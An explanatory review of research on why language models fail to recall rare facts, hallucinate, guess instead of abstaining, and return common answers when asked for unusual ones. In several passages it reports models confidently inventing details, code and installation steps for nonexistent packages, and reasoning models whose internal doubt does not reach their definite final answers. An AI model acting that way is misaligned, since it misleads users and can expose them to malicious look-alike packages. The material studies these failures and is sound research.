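Another explanation that fits the same results is that the options supply the name the model couldn't produce. Given "Love and Money" as an option, the model can check that band for a link to Paterson, then do the same for the other three. This turns one reverse question into four direct ones, so a model could choose correctly even if it had stored the fact in only one direction.

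Some evidence suggests that models store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, taught small models invented facts in one direction and tested them in the other. Ordinary next-token training left reverse accuracy near zero. Two methods that hide parts of a sentence during training raised it to 45% and 86% on facts about fictional celebrities. Accuracy went back to zero when training never required the model to predict the name the reverse question asks for. Even in the successful models, the internal representation of a reversed fact stayed far from that of the original. The researchers looked only for simple linear links between the two, in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the finding may not apply to GPT-5.

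GPT-5 may show a similar pattern, though. It passed in both directions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded. That is close to the 61% expected if success in one direction were independent of success in the other, so GPT-5's recall of a fact in one direction is only a weak predictor of its recall in the other.

### Why requests for little-known things are especially hard

A user who asks for "a little-known Scala library that reads spreadsheets" gives a description and wants a name. Web pages about a library usually name it first and then say what it does, so the model must recall a rare fact in the reverse of the usual order. The two difficulties probably add up. This is an inference, because Calderon and colleagues analysed popularity and direction separately. The request is easier than their reverse questions in one way, since any suitable library will do, but the libraries a model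 recalls most readily are often the ones the user wanted to avoid.

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence. They collected facts from Wikipedia about subjects in technology, tennis and acting, and replaced each name with "the subject". The model was given one fact and had to choose which of several others was about the same subject. This usually requires identifying the subject from the first fact and then recalling the second. A control version of the question included the name.

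For little-known actors, removing the name lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 20.6 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 16.7 points, to about 62%. For famous actors, Claude scored 98.5% without the name, so removing it lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Some loss is expected because people also find a description a weaker clue than a name. The much larger loss for little-known actors is consistent with rarity and reversal compounding each other. The models could reason first and only had to choose from a list, so producing an obscure name unaided is probably harder still.

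Users can check a model's suggestion by reversing the direction of the question. After a model suggests a library, a user can ask "What does this library do?" in a new conversation, which turns the reverse question into a direct one. If the description doesn't match the original request, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A match is weaker evidence that the suggestion is right, because a model can also describe a library that doesn't exist.

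### How reasoning helps recall

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to do this, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts it hadn't stored.

Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, narrowing the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed that gap, from 9 points to 2.

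Naming a band's bassist requires no logical steps, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. More varied answers could make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck, but that wouldn't explain why the models trained to reason were also more consistent, giving the right answer in nearly all of their attempts more often. Deduction from other facts is harder to rule out, but the questions don't call for it, and most of the gains were on facts that the models had already stored.

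The Gemma models had no such training, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. This made the models more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less consistent. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt may therefore do little for someone who reads only one answer.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) proposed two mechanisms by which reasoning improves recall. They used models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. In their main experiments, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They didn't sort the questions by rarity, but they found that reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

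The first is a computational buffer. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens say. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length itself matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

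With its own reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler seems to provide most of the benefit of reasoning when only one answer counts. But filler never fully matched real reasoning when the researchers measured how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right.

The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to reach. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, real facts also led to more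 correct answers than meaningless text.

Priming can also mislead, because the model may get the related facts wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The figures for EntityQuestions were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of that difference could be due to hard questions, which produce both false facts and wrong answers. There was still an effect when they compared attempts at the same question, but it was apparently smaller. Keeping only attempts whose reasoning contained facts, all of them correct, raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

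When a subject is obscure, the related facts are often obscure too, so the model is more likely to recall them wrongly while reasoning and let those errors affect its answer. The large gains on rare facts in the Wikipedia test suggest that reasoning still helps more than it hurts there.

### When a better-known fact gets in the way

A rare fact can also be hard to recall because a similar, better-known one displaces it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The correct answer was Yi Tay, but the model gave Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. A Qwen model, asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, gave Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. In both cases, the answer fits the common part of the question but not the words that should have ruled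 it out.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on artificial statements that came in similar pairs, one common and one rare. The two shared most of their tokens but had different endings. The researchers then counted how often the model gave the common ending when prompted with the rare statement, and divided this by how often it completed the common statement correctly. This relative error rate, R, followed the formula:

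R = α log(P/P₀)

P is the number of examples of the common statement for each example of the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, raising P from 2 to 4 adds as much error as raising it from 50 to 100. The error depends on how common the competing statement is relative to the rare fact, so a model can fail to recall even a fairly common fact and give a very common one instead.

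R rose in the same way as the whole prompt got longer relative to its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the researchers count "singer" as one token out of seven, so the ratio is 7. They report that a model answered "Kim Jong Un". Similarly, GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead". Requests for rare options may have the same problem, since the rest of the prompt can easily outweigh the single word "lesser-known".

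Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models made more of these errors. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models correctly recall less-cited papers. However, the overshadowing experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the artificial statements were random strings of tokens, with no meaning to help a model tell them apart. Size may well have a different effect on recall of real facts in current models.

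The researchers also tested a remedy that changes how the software chooses each token. The method finds a word in the prompt that seems to have too little effect on the model's answer, such as "African", and runs the prompt with and without it. It scores each plausible next token y as log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word). This favors names that "African" makes more likely over famous names that are likely either way. On the researchers' own test, it raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 21.6% to 49.5%. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so ordinary chatbot users can't apply it.

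Models' wrong answers are often, but not always, better known than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked older models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by how many Wikipedia language editions cover it. Depending on the subject, between about 40% and 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer.

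For birthplaces, the median wrong answer had pages in 186 languages and the median right answer had pages in 75, but for film directors the medians were 5 for the wrong answer and 21 for the right one. A big city is also a sensible guess when a model has no stored information about a player, so giving one as the birthplace doesn't show that the model had stored the right town and failed to recall it.

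Ni and colleagues found that, when asked about films and songs, models tended to be more confident in wrong answers that often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the film or song. For example, a model might confidently name a film's producer when asked for its director.

### Reasoning about rare subjects

Some questions require a model to recall a fact and then draw a conclusion from it. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, wrote 15,000 such questions by combining general rules with facts from Wikidata. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. An acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979. The researchers split the questions in half by how many facts Wikidata has about their subjects. Both halves use the same rules, so they require the same reasoning.

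All five models gave fewer correct answers about the rarer subjects, but the differences were small. OpenAI's o3 fell from 68.5% to 67.9%, GPT-5.1 from 60.5% to 57.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had the largest drop, from 43.4% to 39.2%. Even the correct answers contained false details, which were more common for rare subjects.

These drops are much smaller than the 21-point recall gap in the Wikipedia test, partly because two halves differ less in popularity than the top and bottom fifths. The questions also name their subjects, so they test recall in the easier direction, and they state the outcome, which lets a model guess a plausible reason. If a question says that a politician didn't need a visa, a model can give a good answer, "she is a citizen of a country with an exemption", without knowing which country. The extra false details about rare subjects fit this explanation, since a model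 can get the reason right while inventing the specifics.

### Facts that may never have been stored

The encoding rates of 95–98% in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* apply to facts that the researchers chose because models were likely to have stored them. They used Wikipedia because developers tend to prioritise it in training, and they discarded ambiguous facts. The rates therefore don't show how much obscure knowledge a model has. Even the least-viewed Wikipedia article is prominent compared with a local court rule or a software library documented only on a page by its author.

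For specialist material like this, most errors may still occur because the model never learned the facts, as happens with small models even on Wikipedia facts. The low accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found on facts with few training documents could persist there for that reason. Reasoning would then help much less, because it mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored.

Tests that only count the facts a model can state can't show whether it mostly failed to store the missing ones or mostly failed to recall them. In *Beyond Questions*, Llama 4 Scout listed only 6–8% of the reference facts about a subject, whether the subject was rare or common, and just over half of its statements were correct. It may have stored little about these subjects, or much more than it could recall. Calderon and colleagues suggest that their method could work on other collections of text. Applying it to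 court rules or software documentation would show how many specialist facts a model has stored, provided that the text was available when the model was trained.

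## Whether the model answers or admits it does not know

A model that can't recall a fact, or never stored it, can either guess or admit it doesn't know. How often it guesses depends only partly on how much it knows, because two models with the same gaps in knowledge can guess at very different rates. This matters most for rare subjects, where the gaps are largest.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. If a model is asked for a person's birthday, even naming a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting it does not know.

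Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist after the later stages of training. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to pick the ones that guess. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for "I don't know", and even that one may score it lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

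A penalty for mistakes changes the calculation. The researchers suggest setting a confidence threshold t, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is higher, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

As with Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than the threshold. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, as the instructions for some school exams do, so that the model can take it into account.

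In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the percentage of each kind of response when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The last two give the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, first with that prompt and then with one that explained the scoring.

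| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, rule unstated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 7 | 14 |

All four models scored higher when they were told the scoring rule, so they can adjust how often they guess, but they don't adjust enough. When the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

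Abstaining can also lower a model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no answer to a third of the questions, but when the prompt told it always to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed correctly on about a quarter of the questions it had declined.

The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show only the seven-point drop in right answers. Users can do something similar by asking an obscure question in two separate conversations. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but a model can also make the same mistake twice.

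It's unclear how much of models' guessing comes from developers' pursuit of higher test scores. Developers don't always maximise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters wrong. O4-mini is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini later and so evidently accepted a slightly lower score. The large differences in the table also suggest that developers' choices matter a lot.

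### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some indication of whether it knows the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such an indication inside three small open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

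They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The same components distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name. For example, "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name component, while the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name one.

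These components affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name component, the smallest model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name component, it invented facts about a fictional player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

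The researchers found the components in a base model, before it had any training to decline questions, so later training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that lead to an "I can't answer" response appear to be active by default in any conversation, and components that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model said that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name components, it gave Batkin an apparently random sport, such as chess.

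A model can also answer wrongly because it recognizes a name. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated the known-name components, which was apparently enough to suppress the "can't answer" response even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. When the researchers strongly suppressed those components, the model declined to answer.

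The signal therefore seems to depend on whether the model recognizes the name, which is only a rough guide to whether it knows the fact. If so, models should be especially likely to guess at obscure facts about well-known subjects.

The evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the components far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and strengthening the unknown-name components alone didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The models in both papers are also now old.

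A request for rare options may not trigger this mechanism. "Name five lesser-known Scala libraries for reading spreadsheets" contains no unfamiliar name. The model supplies the names, so any signal that a name is unfamiliar would come only after it had started its list. This could be one reason why models invent list items more readily than their answers to direct questions would suggest, but neither paper tested such requests.

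### Obscure details and invented subjects

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle long answers that need details seldom found in training text. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Some of the programming questions ask for lists, such as five Scala libraries that use a particular method to keep a group of computers synchronized.

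Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Outside programming, the prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. An automated judge extracts the claims, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. For programming, it flags any answer that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

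To limit costs, the researchers checked up to five claims per answer in 100 conversations for each field, or at most 1,500 claims. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two people 97% of the time on whether the source was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

The table gives the percentage of claims, or of whole answers for programming, that contained a hallucination.

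| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |

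A true claim counts as a hallucination in these figures if the citation has the wrong year or the source supports only part of the claim, so the figures don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. Without search, the model also has to rely on its training for what a particular paper says, and few web pages repeat that sort of detail.

On the research questions, without search, 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty citation and 84% had content that the source didn't support. Search cut these to 7% and 30%. For GPT-5.2, search cut faulty citations from 28% to 6%, but unsupported content only from 74% to 52%. A real source is therefore weak evidence that the claim attached to it is right. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law, and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

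Older models, at least, made more errors about less common programming languages. GPT-5 without reasoning made something up in 29% of its answers about Python and 63% of those about Scala. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures were 30% and 34%.

Early mistakes can also carry over into later answers. Between 4% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucinations became more common as conversations went on in law, research and medicine, but less common in programming, where follow-up questions usually narrowed the task.

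It is hard to tell from a long answer with citations whether a model tends to guess or abstain, so the researchers wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Four groups covered art and research, using the same question templates for real but little-known items and for invented ones. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, one question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, a real work, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, which doesn't exist. The other three groups covered extremely obscure or invented facts in history, geography and science.

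Models tended to abstain when the artwork or paper was invented but to guess wrongly when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that a niche item leaves some trace in the training text, which gives the model a small chance of being right and so an incentive to guess, whereas an invented item usually leaves none. This fits the Karpathy example, where a familiar name was enough to prompt an answer.

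Another possibility is that some of the invented items were easy to spot. The questions on other subjects included a "Mount Everbriar" and a protein called "Translocase-Z", which both sound made up. A model may do worse on invented items that closely resemble real ones.

### Code for packages that do not exist

Software packages are one such case, and the results there are very different. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, and others named a package, feature or library file that doesn't exist. The models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters.

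The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the other 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They were rarely too cautious, wrongly refusing only one of 1,547 matching requests that could be fulfilled.

The percentage of responses that treated an invented name as real depended heavily on the type of software, as the table shows.

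| Invented item | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94 | 87 |
| Rust package | 87 | 84 |
| C header file | 76 | 68 |
| Go module | 63 | 50 |
| PyPI package (Python) | 63 | 50 |
| Java API | 33 | 15 |

One prompt asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictional npm package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, example code, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Attackers can exploit this by publishing harmful code under the names that models accept or invent.

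The choice of models probably explains part of why models decline to discuss an invented painting but write instructions for an invented package. Fan and colleagues included leading commercial models, while many of the models in the package study were small or old. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both studies used DeepSeek-V3.2, which accepted every invented npm and Rust package.

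The wording of the request also matters. Dasu and colleagues worded their requests in ten ways, including "For our internal docs, write a short example" and "Quick question, how do I". The documentation wording led to hallucinations 64% of the time, the quick question 44%, and a request from someone learning the language 43%. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the requests could explain some of the gap, but the wordings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request.

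However, even a casual question about how to use a package implies that the package exists. When asked how to use the fictional npm package "@secure-io/sanitize", MiniMax-M3, the model with the fewest hallucinations, replied that the package came from Microsoft. The short questions in *HALLUHARD* have similar implications, since asking which gallery represents a painting implies that the painting exists. A false assumption in the prompt therefore can't explain the difference by itself.

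A better explanation may be that models answer when they can easily produce something plausible. A painting's title doesn't indicate its dimensions, but a package's name often describes what the package does. A model can also write convincing code for "dotenv-vault-lite" by imitating code for real packages such as dotenv. The familiar parts of the name may also activate the model's known-name signal, though nobody has tested this on package names.

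In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These cases made up 29% of the hallucinations from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. A model has less opportunity to do this with a short factual question, because it has little left to write after saying that the painting may not exist.

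None of this fully explains why models accepted 94% of the invented npm packages but only 33% of the invented Java APIs. One possible reason is that npm has a huge number of small packages with compound names, so an unfamiliar name isn't suspicious. But that would not explain why models also accepted most of the invented C header files, including one supposedly from OpenSSL, a widely used and well-documented library. Each category had only 6 to 20 prompts, so small differences between categories may be due to chance.

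An experiment that used the same invented names in both factual questions and coding tasks would help distinguish between these explanations. It would also need to test a range of models, because *Beyond Questions* showed that some are poor at recognising invented subjects even without a coding task.

Larger models are much better than smaller ones at recognising impossible requests but only somewhat better at recognising invented software. On mathematically or logically impossible requests, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. On invented packages and features, it fell from 88% to 61%. MiniMax-M3 did much better on the invented items than the other large models, with a rate of 31%, but it sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning without answering.

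The simplest protection for users is to look up a package in its official registry before installing it. They can also ask the model whether the package exists before asking for code, so that it can answer no before it starts on the task.

### Whether reasoning helps models abstain

Reasoning helps models recall stored facts (see the previous section), but it can also make them less willing to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions have no definite answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or ask about something nobody knows. For example, one question asks how much medicine to give a dog and includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

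Training two models to reason reduced their rate of appropriate abstention by 24% on average, compared with the ordinary versions they came from. Letting the models reason for longer improved their accuracy on questions that had answers but generally made them abstain even less. Sometimes a model's reasoning included doubt but its final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't reflect this.

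The guessing incentive could explain this. Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers. If "I don't know" earns nothing, the model learns to always give an answer. In support of this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after each stage of training and found that the models abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable answers.

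Newer results on reasoning are mixed. On the short questions in *HALLUHARD*, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. In *Refusing the Impossible*, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model hallucinated on 68% of requests, compared with 37% for a non-reasoning model of the same size. But MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in that paper, also reasons before it answers. The effect probably depends more on what the developer rewarded during training than on reasoning itself.

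In *AbstentionBench*, model size made almost no difference to how often models abstained appropriately. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did so about equally often. However, most of the test isn't about obscure facts, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The results are better evidence that accuracy and abstention can improve independently than of how current models handle rare subjects.

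### Scoring knowledge and restraint together

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy and errors in one test, because a model can improve its accuracy by guessing and reduce its errors by not answering. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, designed so that only an expert would know the answers. One question is which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 court case. Models can't search, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

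The test reports accuracy and two other figures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It isn't the share of a model's answers that are wrong. It covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and gives the share of those that it answered wrongly. Two imaginary models show how the figures can diverge:

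| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | +30 |
| Model B | 45% | 5% | 50% | 9% | +40 |

Model A's hallucination rate is 30/(30 + 10) = 75%, although only a third of the answers it gives are wrong. Model B answers fewer questions correctly but has a higher net score because it makes few mistakes. The net score subtracts as much for a mistake as it adds for a correct answer, so it rewards answering only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In this example, Model B is the better choice for anyone who would deduct more than 0.6 points for a mistake. Someone who can easily check every answer might prefer Model A.

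When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. An easier test doesn't explain the rise, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

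The most accurate model did not have the lowest hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Its figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left the rest unanswered or only partly answered.

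These models probably guess more in ordinary use than on this test, because few users tell them that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The test questions also all have real answers and name their subjects, so a good score doesn't show that a model will recognize that a package doesn't exist, or stop listing rare options when it runs out of real ones.

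## Why models return common answers when asked for unusual ones

Even when a model makes nothing up and could give dozens of suitable answers, it may give almost everyone the same two or three well-known ones. Researchers call this mode collapse. Pretraining makes answers that appear often in the training data more likely, and the training that turns a base model into a chatbot usually makes them more likely still.

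### How training favors typical answers

A well-trained base model roughly matches the frequencies in its training text, so if 40% of that text's metaphors about time used a river, about 40% of the model's would too. The model's metaphors would be as varied as those in the text, but rivers would still come up most often. Asking for something "lesser-known" makes unusual answers more likely, though probably by less than users hope, because articles about hidden gems tend to name the same fairly famous examples.

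In later training, developers commonly collect people's ratings of responses and train the model to write responses that would score well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor familiar text because people find it easier to read and more believable. They model the rating of a response y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

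Here r_true is how good the response really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise. The constant α measures typicality bias, the extra credit that a response earns just for being probable. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The model that best balances the rating against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to:

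π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and equally good responses keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any bias raises γ above 1, which makes common responses more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the base model gives a river metaphor a 40% probability and six equally good alternatives 10% each. The river metaphor's probability rises to 73% at γ = 2 and 91% at γ = 3.

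The formula also shows why requests for rare answers are hard to meet. If a common answer is R times as probable as a rare one in the base model, the chatbot is more likely to give the rare answer only if that answer's true quality is higher by more than βγ ln R. Rarity can count toward quality when the user has asked for it, but typicality bias multiplies the required advantage by γ.

To test whether α is above zero, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more probable response more helpful, and the researchers estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another. However, equally correct responses can still differ in quality,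 since more probable text may also be clearer or better organized. These values also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers estimated them from probabilities per token, not for whole responses.

Ratings are only one cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured how varied a 70-billion-parameter model's poems were at each stage of training. They converted each poem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between embeddings. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. So the larger drop came before the preference training that the formula describes.

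*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a similar decline at each stage in another model, OLMo 2, and also a decline in a Mistral model that, according to public descriptions, had supervised fine-tuning but no training on ratings. Additional training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a model given trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining showed no decline. But fine-tuning can leave a model's answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

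Some of a model's habits come from specific training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers that structure a chat also make responses to open-ended prompts more alike, even at settings that make the choice of tokens more random.

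### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose to remedy this by asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. Their standard prompt requests five responses, sampled from either the full distribution or its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. They reason that "Tell me a joke about coffee" most typically gets one stale joke, but that a varied set becomes the most typical reply when the prompt requests a distribution of jokes.

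Jang and colleagues' experiments support part of this reasoning. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it did so correctly. This task was easy because the prompt stated the numbers, but the approach also worked on 100 questions from real opinion surveys. When GPT-4o estimated how the public had answered, its error was less than half what it was when it answered repeatedly as different respondents.

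When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. Forbidding the most typical answer may therefore just produce the next most typical one.

In creative writing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that asking for probabilities made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one response at a time. They also had people rate pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

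| Task | One response per request | List of responses | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
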